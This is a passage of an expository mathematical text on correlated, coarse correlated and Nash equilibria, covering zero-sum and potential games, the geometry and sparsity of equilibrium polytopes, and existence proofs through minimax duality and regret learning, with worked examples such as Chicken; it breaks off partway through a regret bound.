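In a two-player zero-sum game, let u be player 1's payoff, so player 2's is −u. By von Neumann's theorem, there is a number v, called the value of the game, such that player 1 has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's expected payoff to at most v. Such strategies are called optimal.

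Let p be a coarse correlated equilibrium with marginal distributions p₁ and p₂, and let e be player 1's expected payoff. Player 1 cannot gain by choosing a fixed action, so

e ≥ max_b u(b, p₂) ≥ v.

The second inequality holds because no strategy of player 2 can hold player 1's best response below v. Similarly, player 2 cannot gain by choosing a fixed action, so

e ≤ min_c u(p₁, c) ≤ v,

since no strategy of player 1 can guarantee more than v. Therefore e = v, and all the inequalities hold with equality. The marginal p₂ holds player 1 to v and p₁ guarantees v, so both are optimal, and independent play of p₁ and p₂ is a Nash equilibrium. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, gives a related proof that every correlated equilibrium yields the value.

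The converse also holds. If both marginals are optimal and player 1's expected payoff is v, no fixed action gives either player more than p does, so p is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a scheme that chooses each of the three ties with probability 1/3 meets these conditions, because each player makes each gesture a third of the time and the average payoff is 0. A scheme that chooses each of the other six pairs of gestures with probability 1/6 meets them for the same reason.

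Correlated equilibrium is more restrictive. When player 1 hears a recommendation a₁, their best response earns at least v, because they can earn at least v against any distribution of player 2's actions, including the conditional distribution p(· | a₁). These payoffs average v across the recommendations, so each must equal v. Each conditional distribution is therefore an optimal strategy for player 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the only optimal strategy plays each gesture with probability 1/3, so every recommendation leaves the player who hears it with the same beliefs. The only correlated equilibrium is then the Nash equilibrium, although there are infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria.

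An approximate version is useful for learning, since average play may only be close to an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that if no player can gain more than ε by rejecting a scheme, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from independent play of its marginals. In the notation above, max_b u(b, p₂) is at most e + ε and min_c u(p₁, c) is at least e − ε. Both u(p₁, p₂) and the payoffs from either player's best deviation therefore lie between e − ε and e + ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε.

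These results require two players. Suppose we add a bystander to Chicken who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the drivers' total payoff. The three payoffs sum to zero, but the drivers' incentives are unchanged, so correlation still helps them.

### Strategically zero-sum games

Some two-player games have the same incentives as a zero-sum game although their payoffs do not add up to zero. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on player 2's action, does not change player 1's preferences between their own strategies. The added amount cancels out of every inequality in the three definitions, so the equilibria stay the same. Any game that such changes to both players' payoffs can turn into a zero-sum game is strategically zero-sum in Moulin and Vial's sense.

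A two-by-two game from Seven is an example. To make it zero-sum, we triple the row player's payoffs and double the column player's. We then subtract 2 from the row player's payoff if the column player chooses Left and 3 if they choose Right, and 1 from the column player's payoff if the row player chooses Down.

| Actions | Original payoffs | After multiplying | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
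| Up, Left | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 |
| Up, Right | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down, Left | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Down, Right | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | −3, 3 |

In the zero-sum version, any coarse correlated equilibrium gives the same payoffs as the Nash equilibrium formed from its marginals. Undoing the adjustments preserves this equality, because the amounts added back depend only on the opponent's marginal. Every coarse correlated equilibrium in the original game therefore gives the players the same payoffs as some Nash equilibrium.

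In Seven's game, the only equilibrium of any of the three kinds gives the row player 1/2 and the column player 2/3. Some joint distributions would give both players more. One puts probability 3/10 on (Up, Right) and 7/30 on each other pair, which gives average payoffs of 8/15 and 7/10. But the column player would reject it, because always playing Right would give them 14/15.

These are the games in which, as Moulin and Vial found, no correlation scheme can improve on a Nash equilibrium that mixes all the actions. Chicken is not one of them. For each driver, the payoffs when both choose the same action minus the payoffs when they choose different ones give 6 + 0 − 2 − 7 = −3. The permitted adjustments can change the size of these two numbers but not their signs, and in a zero-sum game the numbers must be negatives of each other, so no adjustment makes Chicken zero-sum. The three-cell distribution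 improves on its mixed equilibrium.

### Concave potential games

In some economic games with infinitely many actions, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray trace these results to a 1996 paper by Liu on Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose how much to produce. Liu assumed that the market price falls linearly with total output and that each firm has a constant cost per unit. Neyman generalised the result in 1997 to potential games in which each player chooses from a convex set, such as an interval of quantities. If the potential is smooth and concave and payoffs are bounded, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of action profiles that maximise the potential. If the potential is also strictly concave and the sets of actions are closed and bounded, there is exactly one correlated equilibrium. Ui later extended the uniqueness result to games that have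 no potential but satisfy a condition Rosen had used to prove that a Nash equilibrium is unique.

A potential alone does not guarantee a unique correlated equilibrium. Chicken has a potential, equal to 0 if both drivers swerve, 1 if exactly one does and −1 if they crash. It reaches its maximum at both pure equilibria but is lower at mixtures between them, so its extension to mixed strategies is not concave, and Chicken accordingly has many correlated equilibria.

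Uniqueness of coarse correlated equilibrium requires different assumptions. In *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, Harks and von Falkenhausen (2018) studied Cournot markets in which the price falls linearly with output and no firm's cost per additional unit falls as it produces more. They showed that in every coarse correlated equilibrium, average outputs form the Nash equilibrium and the total output in each market never varies. If total output did vary, at least one firm would gain by rejecting the scheme and always producing its average output. Because the price is linear, the variation would reduce the industry's average revenue, and it could not reduce its average costs, so the firms' gains from refusing separately would add up to a positive number.

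Individual outputs can still vary if the cost per unit is constant. In the duopoly where firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), suppose a coin toss decides which firm produces 2/5 and which produces 4/15. Total output is always 2/3, as in the Nash equilibrium, and each firm still averages the Nash profit of 1/9. A firm that ignores the coin toss and chooses its own output can average at most 1/9, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a firm told to produce 2/5 knows its rival will produce 4/15 and would rather produce 11/30. If each additional unit costs strictly more than the last, individual outputs cannot vary in a single market.

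The duopoly in the previous section, where a coin toss decides which firm shuts down, has a strictly concave potential, so by Neyman's theorem it has only one correlated equilibrium. But the firms' cost per unit falls with output, which violates Harks and von Falkenhausen's assumption. Coarse correlation can raise profits there because concentrating production in one firm saves costs.

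## The shape and size of the three sets

The correlated equilibria of a finite game form a polytope, and so do its coarse correlated equilibria. The Nash equilibria are the points in either polytope where the players' actions are independent, and they usually form a less regular set, such as a few isolated points.

### Mixtures of equilibria

A joint distribution consists of M = m₁ × … × mₙ probabilities, one for each action profile. The sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria each contain the distributions whose probabilities are non-negative, add up to one, and satisfy finitely many incentive inequalities. These conditions are all linear in the probabilities, so each set is a polytope and therefore convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

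Independence requires each p(a) to equal a product of marginal probabilities, which is not a linear condition. Suppose a coin toss chooses between the two pure equilibria of Chicken. Each driver then swerves half the time, so a product distribution would put probability 1/4 on every cell, including the crash. The coin toss puts 1/2 on each of two cells, so it is not a Nash equilibrium. Averaging each driver's strategies separately doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium either, because if one driver swerves with probability 1/2, the other does better by always swerving.

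The coin toss is a correlated equilibrium because both pure equilibria are correlated equilibria and the set of correlated equilibria is convex. By the same argument, every mixture of Nash equilibria in any finite game is a correlated equilibrium. Players can implement such a mixture by watching a public lottery and playing the Nash equilibrium it selects. Chicken also has correlated equilibria that are not mixtures of Nash equilibria. One is the three-cell distribution, which gives each driver a higher payoff than any such mixture can give both drivers at once.

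### The correlated equilibria of Chicken as a solid

The joint distributions for Chicken form a tetrahedron whose corners are the four action profiles. The distributions that satisfy the incentive inequalities form a smaller solid with five corners.

| Corner | Both swerve | Only row swerves | Only column swerves | Crash | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 7 |
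| Pure Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67, 4.67 |
| Highest total payoff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Lowest total payoff | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

The solid consists of two triangular pyramids joined at a common base. The corners of the base are the three Nash equilibria, so the base contains exactly their mixtures. One pyramid has its tip at the correlated equilibrium that gives each driver 5.25, and the other at the one that gives each driver 3.6. The two pyramids fill 13/90 of the tetrahedron, or about 14%. On a graph of the two drivers' payoffs, the correlated equilibria cover a quadrilateral, and the mixtures of Nash equilibria cover a triangle with about a tenth of its area.

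This shape is typical of games with two players and two actions each. If neither player is ever indifferent between their actions once they know the other's, the correlated equilibria form either a single point, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or two pyramids joined in this way. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) confirm this in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*. They also show that in larger games, except for special payoffs, the polytope of correlated equilibria either has the highest possible dimension, M − 1, or is equivalent to the full-dimensional polytope of a smaller game obtained by deleting actions.

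*Correlated Equilibria of Games with Many Players* (1998) shows that the correlated equilibria of an n-player game occupy, on average, less than 2⁻ⁿ of the set of joint distributions. Even so, when n is large, a game very probably has exponentially many correlated equilibria in n, no two of which put positive probability on the same action profile.

### How many profiles a corner uses

Correlated equilibrium has Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) incentive inequalities, and coarse correlated equilibrium has Σ mᵢ. The number of inequalities limits how many profiles can have positive probability at a corner of the corresponding polytope.

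A corner is the only point that satisfies some set of the polytope's conditions as equations. Determining M unknown probabilities takes at least M equations. One equation makes the probabilities add up to one, and K incentive inequalities supply at most K more. The remaining equations, at least M − 1 − K of them, must each set a probability to zero, so at most K + 1 profiles can have positive probability. This bound is 1 + Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) for correlated equilibrium and 1 + Σ mᵢ for coarse correlated equilibrium.

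| Game | Action profiles | Bound for a correlated corner | Bound for a coarse corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Ten players, two actions each | 1,024 | 21 | 21 |
| Ten players, ten actions each | 10,000,000,000 | 901 | 101 |

Every non-empty polytope has a corner, so every finite game has equilibria this sparse. Germano and Lugosi (2006) proved the result for correlated equilibrium in *Existence of sparsely supported correlated equilibria*. The bound is useful mainly in games with many players. If two players have N actions each, it is 1 + 2N(N − 1), which is at least N², the total number of profiles. In rock-paper-scissors, the only correlated equilibrium uses all nine profiles.

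The coarse polytope of rock-paper-scissors has the same form as the solid for Chicken. The players always tie at one tip and never tie at the other. Each of the three corners of the common base puts probability 1/3 on one tie and on each of the two profiles that pair the other two gestures with each other. The Nash equilibrium lies at the centre of the base. No corner uses more than six profiles, which is below the bound of seven.

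### Rational and irrational probabilities

If all payoffs are rational numbers, the equations that determine a corner have rational coefficients. Solving them requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so every probability at a corner is rational. A mediator can then draw the recommendations from a finite number of equally likely tickets.

Nash equilibria lack this guarantee when there are more than two players. With two players, each player's indifference conditions are linear in the other's probabilities, and a game with rational payoffs has at least one rational Nash equilibrium. With three players, the conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities. The table shows *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies*, an example from the documentation of the game theory software Gambit. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses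 Left or Right, and player 3 chooses A or B. Each cell lists the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Left, A | Right, A | Left, B | Right, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

Whatever player 3 does, player 1 prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, while player 2 prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom. Players 1 and 2 must therefore both mix. If player 3 chooses A with probability r, their indifference conditions give

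Pr(Left) = (2 − r)/(3 + r) and Pr(Top) = (3 − 2r)/(4 − r).

If player 3 always chose A, these probabilities would be 1/4 and 1/3, and B would pay 3/2 instead of 1/6. If player 3 always chose B, they would be 2/3 and 3/4, and A would pay 1 instead of 1/4. Player 3 must therefore mix too, which requires

2 Pr(Top) Pr(Left) = 3 Pr(Bottom) Pr(Right).

Substituting the two formulas gives 2r² + 23r − 9 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√601 − 23)/4, or about 0.379. This is irrational, and so are the other players' probabilities.

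A mediator draws one of five tickets at random. One ticket recommends (Top, Left, A), two recommend (Top, Right, A), one recommends (Bottom, Left, B) and one recommends (Bottom, Right, B). Each player strictly prefers to follow every recommendation. The average payoffs are 1, 1.4 and 1, all higher than the payoffs of about 0.84, 0.85 and 0.59 in the only Nash equilibrium.

Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, proved that every three-player game with two actions per player and whole-number payoffs has a Nash equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using only rational numbers and square roots. For every larger number of players, they constructed a game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 whose only Nash equilibrium has probabilities that no formula made of rational numbers and roots can express.

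### Nash equilibria at corners and on the boundary

All three Nash equilibria of Chicken are corners of the correlated equilibrium polytope. In the three-player game above, the Nash equilibrium cannot be a corner because its probabilities are irrational. A second reason is that it gives positive probability to all eight strategy profiles, and a corner can do so for at most seven.

Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) generalise this in *Extreme Equilibria*. They show that a regular Nash equilibrium, one that changes only slightly when the payoffs do, is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. Counting profiles and equations is not enough to prove this if the players mix over very different numbers of actions. For example, if player 1 mixes four actions and two others mix two each, there are 16 profiles but as many as 17 equations. Such an equilibrium cannot be regular, however,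 because player 1 is indifferent between four actions only if three equations hold, and the two opponents have only two free probabilities between them.

A Nash equilibrium that is not a corner of the set of correlated equilibria is an average of other correlated equilibria. A planner maximising a weighted sum of the profiles' probabilities can therefore do better by choosing another correlated equilibrium, unless several tie for the best. Rudov and colleagues show that, for almost all payoffs, correlation can raise the players' total payoff above that of any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise. It also follows that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, either two players randomise in it or none do.

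*On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* (Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen, 2004) proves that Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of the polytope even when they are not corners. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (2022) states more precisely that they lie on faces of dimension at most M − 2, one less than the dimension of the set of all joint distributions. The theorem excludes trivial games in which no player's action ever affects their own payoff. In those games every joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium, and Nash equilibria can lie anywhere among them.

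The proof has two cases. If a Nash equilibrium gives some profile probability zero, it lies on the face where that probability is zero. Otherwise every player uses all their actions and is indifferent between them, so every incentive inequality holds with equality. In a non-trivial game, at least one of these equalities restricts p and so reduces the dimension by one. A similar argument works for the coarse polytope, because a player in a Nash equilibrium gets the same payoff from following the recommendations as from always playing any one action they use.

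Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* describes games that seem to contradict the theorem because they have a Nash equilibrium in the relative interior of the polytope. A set's relative interior is its interior within its own dimension. For example, the relative interior of a line segment is the segment without its endpoints, even though a segment drawn in a square has no interior relative to the square. In the following game from the paper, the column player can choose Right to opt out of matching pennies.

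| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every correlated equilibrium, the row player chooses each row with probability 1/2, and the column player independently opts out with some probability q and otherwise chooses Left or Centre with equal probability. These distributions form a line segment as q varies from 0 to 1. All of them are Nash equilibria, including those in the segment's relative interior, where q is strictly between 0 and 1.

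This is consistent with the boundary theorem. The game's joint distributions form a five-dimensional set, and every point on the segment satisfies the incentive inequalities between Top and Bottom with equality, so the face that contains the Nash equilibria is the entire polytope. If the polytope had the full dimension M − 1, that face would be only part of it, and no Nash equilibrium could lie in the relative interior. Gambit's *Catalog of games* lists an example from Nau and colleagues' paper, a three-player game with a four-dimensional polytope and a line segment of Nash equilibria in its relative interior.

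An action is coherent if at least one correlated equilibrium uses it. Viossat showed that some Nash equilibrium lies in the relative interior of the set of correlated equilibria if and only if, in every correlated equilibrium, players are indifferent between all their coherent actions after any recommendation they receive. Every two-player zero-sum game meets this condition. In almost all two-player games, however, either there is only one correlated equilibrium or all the Nash equilibria lie on the relative boundary.

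### How far payoffs can differ

In a two-player game, Nash equilibria may give both players much less than correlated equilibria do, and there is no general limit on the gap. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2010) proved this in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*. For any finite collection of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, and any convex polygon that contains them, some two-player game has exactly the rectangles as its Nash equilibrium payoffs and the polygon as its correlated equilibrium payoffs. The rectangles and the polygon may shrink to segments or points. Conversely, the payoffs in every two-player game have this form.

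The following game uses their construction to produce a gap of 99 for each player.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 101, 99 | 99, 101 | 0, 100 |
| **R2** | 99, 101 | 0, 0 | 101, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **R3** | 101, 99 | 99, 101 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **R4** | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a mediator draws one of the six cells with payoffs of 101 and 99 in some order, each with probability 1/6. A row player told to play R1 expects the column player to play C2 or C3 with equal probability, and gets 100 on average by obeying. Switching to R4 also gives 100, and the other rows give less. The same holds for every other recommendation, so this is a correlated equilibrium with an expected payoff of 100 for each player.

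If the mediator made (R1, C3) more likely than (R1, C2), a row player who heard R1 would switch to R4. Applying this argument to each recommendation shows that all six cells must be equally likely in any correlated equilibrium that uses them, and that the zero cells on the diagonal must have probability zero. Players choosing independently cannot produce this pattern, so the only Nash equilibrium is (R4, C4), which gives each player a payoff of 1.

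The example relies on exact indifference, but the gap between Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs can be large without it. For any finite set of payoffs and any polygon containing it, Lehrer and colleagues constructed games whose Nash payoffs are as close as desired to the finite set and whose correlated equilibrium payoffs are as close as desired to the polygon. Both remain close after small changes in the games' payoffs.

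### Approximate equilibria with few profiles

*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) argues that equilibria that put positive probability on many profiles are hard to implement and that people are unlikely to adopt them. Equilibria with far fewer profiles may exist if players tolerate a small incentive to deviate. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average from any deviation that the equilibrium concept considers. The results below assume payoffs between 0 and 1.

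In a two-player game with N actions each, some ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium puts positive probability on at most a constant times (log N)/ε² profiles. Drawing k profiles at random from an exact equilibrium and weighting the draws equally gives such an equilibrium when k is large enough. For any fixed action, the probability that the sample average of the gain from deviating to it is off by more than ε falls exponentially in kε². There are 2N such actions, so k of order (log N)/ε² is enough to keep all the errors within ε at once.

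Correlated equilibrium must rule out gains from every map from recommended actions to played actions, and each player has Nᴺ of these maps. The same sampling argument would therefore need about N log N/ε² profiles. In 2014, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz showed that far fewer, about log² N/ε⁴, are enough. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that some games need this many, provided ε is small but not too small relative to N.

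The difficult games are zero-sum, with each payoff chosen at random from two values. If a recommended row leaves only a few columns possible, one of the N random rows probably does well against most of them, so the row player gains by switching to it. To prevent this, each recommended row must leave about log N/ε² columns possible, and each recommended column must leave about log N/ε² rows possible, which makes about (log N/ε²)² profiles in total. This intuition assumes that the profiles are equally likely, but the proof also covers unequal probabilities.

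Babichenko and colleagues showed that every game with n players and m actions each has an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that puts equal weight on k profiles, with repetitions allowed, for any k greater than 2(ln m + ln n)/ε². A game with a thousand players and two actions each therefore needs at most 1,521 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ profiles for ε = 0.1. They asked whether the number of profiles has to grow with n.

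Martin Balko and T. Čížek proved that some games with two actions per player need at least a constant times log n/(ε² log(1/ε)) equally weighted profiles. They had help from Bolzano, a system in which several language models propose and check proofs. According to Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) in *Bolzano*, a human researcher suggested the direction of the proof, and the system established the dependence on n in its first round of work. It spent three more rounds improving the dependence on ε, which still differs from the upper bound by a factor of log(1/ε).

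## Why correlated and coarse correlated equilibria exist without Nash's theorem

Nash's theorem and the two inclusions show that all three kinds of equilibrium exist in every finite game. For correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, this argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find a point in a set defined by linear inequalities. Two more direct proofs exist, one that treats the search for an equilibrium as a zero-sum game and another that has the players learn from repeated play. Both lead to methods for computing equilibria, and the first extends to some infinite games that have no Nash equilibrium.

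Hart and Schmeidler (1989), in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, used linear duality to prove directly that correlated equilibria exist. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, independently found a similar proof somewhat later and interpreted it as a test of whether the players are jointly rational.

### A zero-sum game between a mediator and an opponent

The mediator plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who tries to show that the mediator's scheme is not an equilibrium. The mediator chooses an action profile, and the opponent chooses one player and one deviation for that player. The opponent's payoff is what the player would gain by deviating.

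The mediator and the opponent may both randomise. A mixed strategy for the mediator is a joint distribution p. A mixed strategy for the opponent, which we call a bet, is a probability distribution over the possible deviations. The distribution p is an equilibrium exactly when no deviation has a positive expected gain. An equilibrium therefore exists if and only if the mediator has a mixed strategy that does not lose on average against any bet.

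The table shows the opponent's winnings in Chicken when the deviations are those for correlated equilibrium. The recommendation to the row driver comes first.

| Mediator recommends | Row: Swerve to Straight | Row: Straight to Swerve | Column: Swerve to Straight | Column: Straight to Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, Swerve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve, Straight | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight, Swerve | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
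| Straight, Straight | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the mediator uses a traffic light, which gives each of the middle two rows probability 1/2, the columns average −1, −1/2, −1 and −1/2. Every bet then loses at least 1/2 on average, so the traffic light is a correlated equilibrium.

We cannot simply guess such a strategy in an unfamiliar game. It is easier to let the mediator see the bet first and answer only that bet. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not change the value of a finite zero-sum game. So if the mediator can hold each bet to zero after seeing it, some single distribution p holds every bet to zero, and p is an equilibrium.

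Von Neumann's first proof of the minimax theorem used arguments similar to fixed-point theorems, but the theorem can be proved without them. Roughgarden (2017) derives it from linear programming duality in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

### Answering bets on fixed actions

For coarse correlated equilibrium, each deviation has the form "player i always plays b". Let wᵢ(b) be the weight that the opponent puts on it, and let Wᵢ be the total weight on player i's deviations. Farina (2024), in *Computation of exact equilibria*, adapts Hart and Schmeidler's proof to this case. The mediator draws the players' actions independently and gives each action a probability proportional to the weight on it:

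xᵢ(b) = wᵢ(b)/Wᵢ.

If the opponent puts no weight on player i, this formula divides by zero, and the mediator may recommend anything to player i.

Write x for the resulting list of mixed strategies. The opponent's expected winnings from player i are

Σ_b wᵢ(b) uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − Wᵢ uᵢ(x).

If Wᵢ is positive, wᵢ(b) = Wᵢxᵢ(b), so the sum equals Wᵢ times player i's average payoff when they draw b from xᵢ. That average payoff is uᵢ(x), so the two terms cancel. If Wᵢ is zero, both terms are zero for any xᵢ. The opponent's average payoff is therefore zero, and the minimax theorem gives a coarse correlated equilibrium.

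For example, in Moulin and Vial's game, suppose the opponent puts weight 1/2 on "row always plays Top", 1/4 on "row always plays Middle" and 1/4 on "column always plays Left". The mediator then recommends Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3 to the row player, and Left to the column player. Against Left, Top gives the row player 3 and Middle gives 1, so the row player averages 7/3. Always playing Top would gain 2/3, and always playing Middle would lose 4/3. Weighted, these deviations contribute 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and 1/4 × (−4/3) = −1/3, which cancel. The column player's deviation contributes 0, because the column player is already always playing Left.

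This answer is not an equilibrium, because the row player would rather always play Top. An opponent who knew the answer in advance could put all the weight on Top and win 2/3. But the mediator chooses the answer after seeing the opponent's bet, so it only has to neutralise that bet.

### Answering bets on swaps

For correlated equilibrium, the opponent bets on swaps such as "player i plays b when told a". Let wᵢ(a, b) be the weight on this swap. The mediator again draws the recommendations independently, so a player who hears a recommendation still expects the others to play x₋ᵢ. Let Uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) be the payoff from b against them. The opponent's expected winnings from player i are

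Σₐ Σ_b xᵢ(a) wᵢ(a, b) [Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a)].

In this sum, the total coefficient on Uᵢ(b) is

Σₐ xᵢ(a) wᵢ(a, b) − xᵢ(b) Σ_c wᵢ(b, c).

We can read this as a flow of probability between actions. The first term is the probability that the bet moves into b from another action, and the second is the probability that it moves out of b. If the two are equal for every action, every coefficient is zero and the opponent wins nothing, whatever the payoffs are.

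To find probabilities with this property, the mediator treats the bet as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are player i's actions. From action a, the process moves to b with probability wᵢ(a, b) and otherwise stays at a. The mediator needs a stationary distribution, a distribution that stays the same after another step of the process.

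Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution. To find one, we can start from any distribution, run the chain for T steps, and average the distributions along the way. Applying one more step to this average replaces its first term with a new last term, so the probabilities change by at most 2/T in total. Since the set of distributions is closed and bounded, some sequence of these averages converges as T grows, and its limit is stationary. If the opponent has put no weight on player i, the chain never moves, so every distribution is stationary.

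Suppose the opponent bets on three swaps by one player in rock-paper-scissors: 0.2 on Rock to Paper, 0.1 on Paper to Scissors and 0.1 on Scissors to Rock. The mediator recommends Rock with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.4. The flow along each swap is then 0.04, and the opponent's winnings from this player are

0.04 × [(U(Paper) − U(Rock)) + (U(Scissors) − U(Paper)) + (U(Rock) − U(Scissors))] = 0.

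With two actions, the stationary distribution is even simpler. Suppose the opponent makes the following bet in Chicken.

| Driver | Weight on Swerve to Straight | Weight on Straight to Swerve | Mediator recommends Swerve with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 |
| Column | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 |

When the column driver swerves a third of the time, the row driver gets 10/3 from swerving and 7/3 from going Straight. The bet on switching from Swerve to Straight therefore contributes 0.3 × 1/4 × (−1) = −0.075, and the bet on switching from Straight to Swerve contributes 0.1 × 3/4 × 1 = 0.075. The column driver's two bets contribute −1/6 and 1/6. The four contributions sum to zero, so the mediator breaks even, although the drivers crash half the time under this scheme.

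The existence proof for coarse correlated equilibria is a special case of the proof for correlated equilibria. A bet on "always play b" is a bet on switching to b after every recommendation, so the flow into b is wᵢ(b) and the flow out of b is xᵢ(b)Wᵢ. Setting these equal gives the proportional rule.

Nau and McCardle acknowledge that a stationary distribution is also a fixed point. But the map is linear, and the existence of a fixed point for every linear map from a simplex to itself is a much weaker result than Brouwer's theorem, which covers every continuous map.

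### What a winning bet proves

Nau and McCardle use a version of linear duality to prove more than existence. They show that an action profile has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium if and only if no collection of bets wins at that profile without losing at any other. Finding such a collection therefore proves that the profile has zero probability in every correlated equilibrium.

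They apply this to the following game, which comes from the economist Douglas Bernheim.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

No action is strictly dominated by another, and each outer action is a best response to some outer action of the other player. But suppose the opponent bets one unit on each swap from an outer action to the middle one. If both players choose outer actions, one would gain 5 by switching and the other would lose 2, so the opponent wins 3. If only one player chooses an outer action, the opponent wins 1. If neither does, the opponent wins nothing.

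The expected winnings cannot be positive in a correlated equilibrium, so every profile except (Middle, Centre) must have probability zero. Since a correlated equilibrium exists, it must put probability one on (Middle, Centre), which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

### Why the duality proof does not reach Nash equilibrium

The mediator answers every bet with a product distribution, but the equilibrium that the minimax theorem provides need not be a product distribution. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) calls this a "somewhat mysterious quality" of the proofs. It happens because the minimax theorem lets the mediator mix different answers, and mixing can destroy independence. For example, a traffic light that alternates between the two pure equilibria of Chicken correlates the players' actions. If the mediator could use only product distributions, its set of strategies would no longer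 be convex and the minimax theorem would not apply.

Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar tried to prove Nash's theorem without a fixed-point argument. They looked for correlated equilibria that met increasingly strong symmetry conditions, so that only mixtures of Nash equilibria would remain in the limit. But Sergiu Hart and Eran Shmaya found an error, which Stein (2010) explains in *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria*. One step of the proof treated recommendations of actions with the same payoffs as interchangeable, although they can carry different information.

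Hart also found an example in which the mediator's answer can meet the stronger conditions only by using the probability √α/(√α + √β), where α and β are weights in the bet. The method in the proof only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the weights, so it cannot produce these square roots. Stein reported that the error had not been fixed, although much of the rest of the work was still valid.

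### Existence from repeated play

The other proof does not use the minimax theorem. Suppose the players play the same game for T rounds and each tracks their regrets. To avoid randomness in the proof, each player announces a mixed strategy in every round, and we calculate expected payoffs without drawing actions. Assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that player i has m actions.

Player i keeps a total regret for each action b. After each round, they add to it the payoff b would have earned minus the expected payoff of the mixed strategy they used. In the next round, they play each action with positive regret with probability proportional to that regret, and never play the others. If no regret is positive, they may play anything. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) study this rule with randomly drawn actions.

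In Chicken, with the original payoffs and both drivers starting at 1/2, the first rounds go as follows. The drivers' positions are symmetric, so the same numbers apply to both.

| Round | Probability of Swerve | Payoff from Swerve | Payoff from Straight | Total regret for Swerve | Total regret for Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
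| 3 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

In the fifth round, each driver swerves with probability 1.14/(1.14 + 0.58), or about 0.66.

To bound the regrets in general, let R⁺(b) be the total regret for b if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let r(b) be the regret that the next round adds. The sum of the squares of the positive regrets rises in that round by at most

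2 Σ_b R⁺(b) r(b) + Σ_b r(b)².

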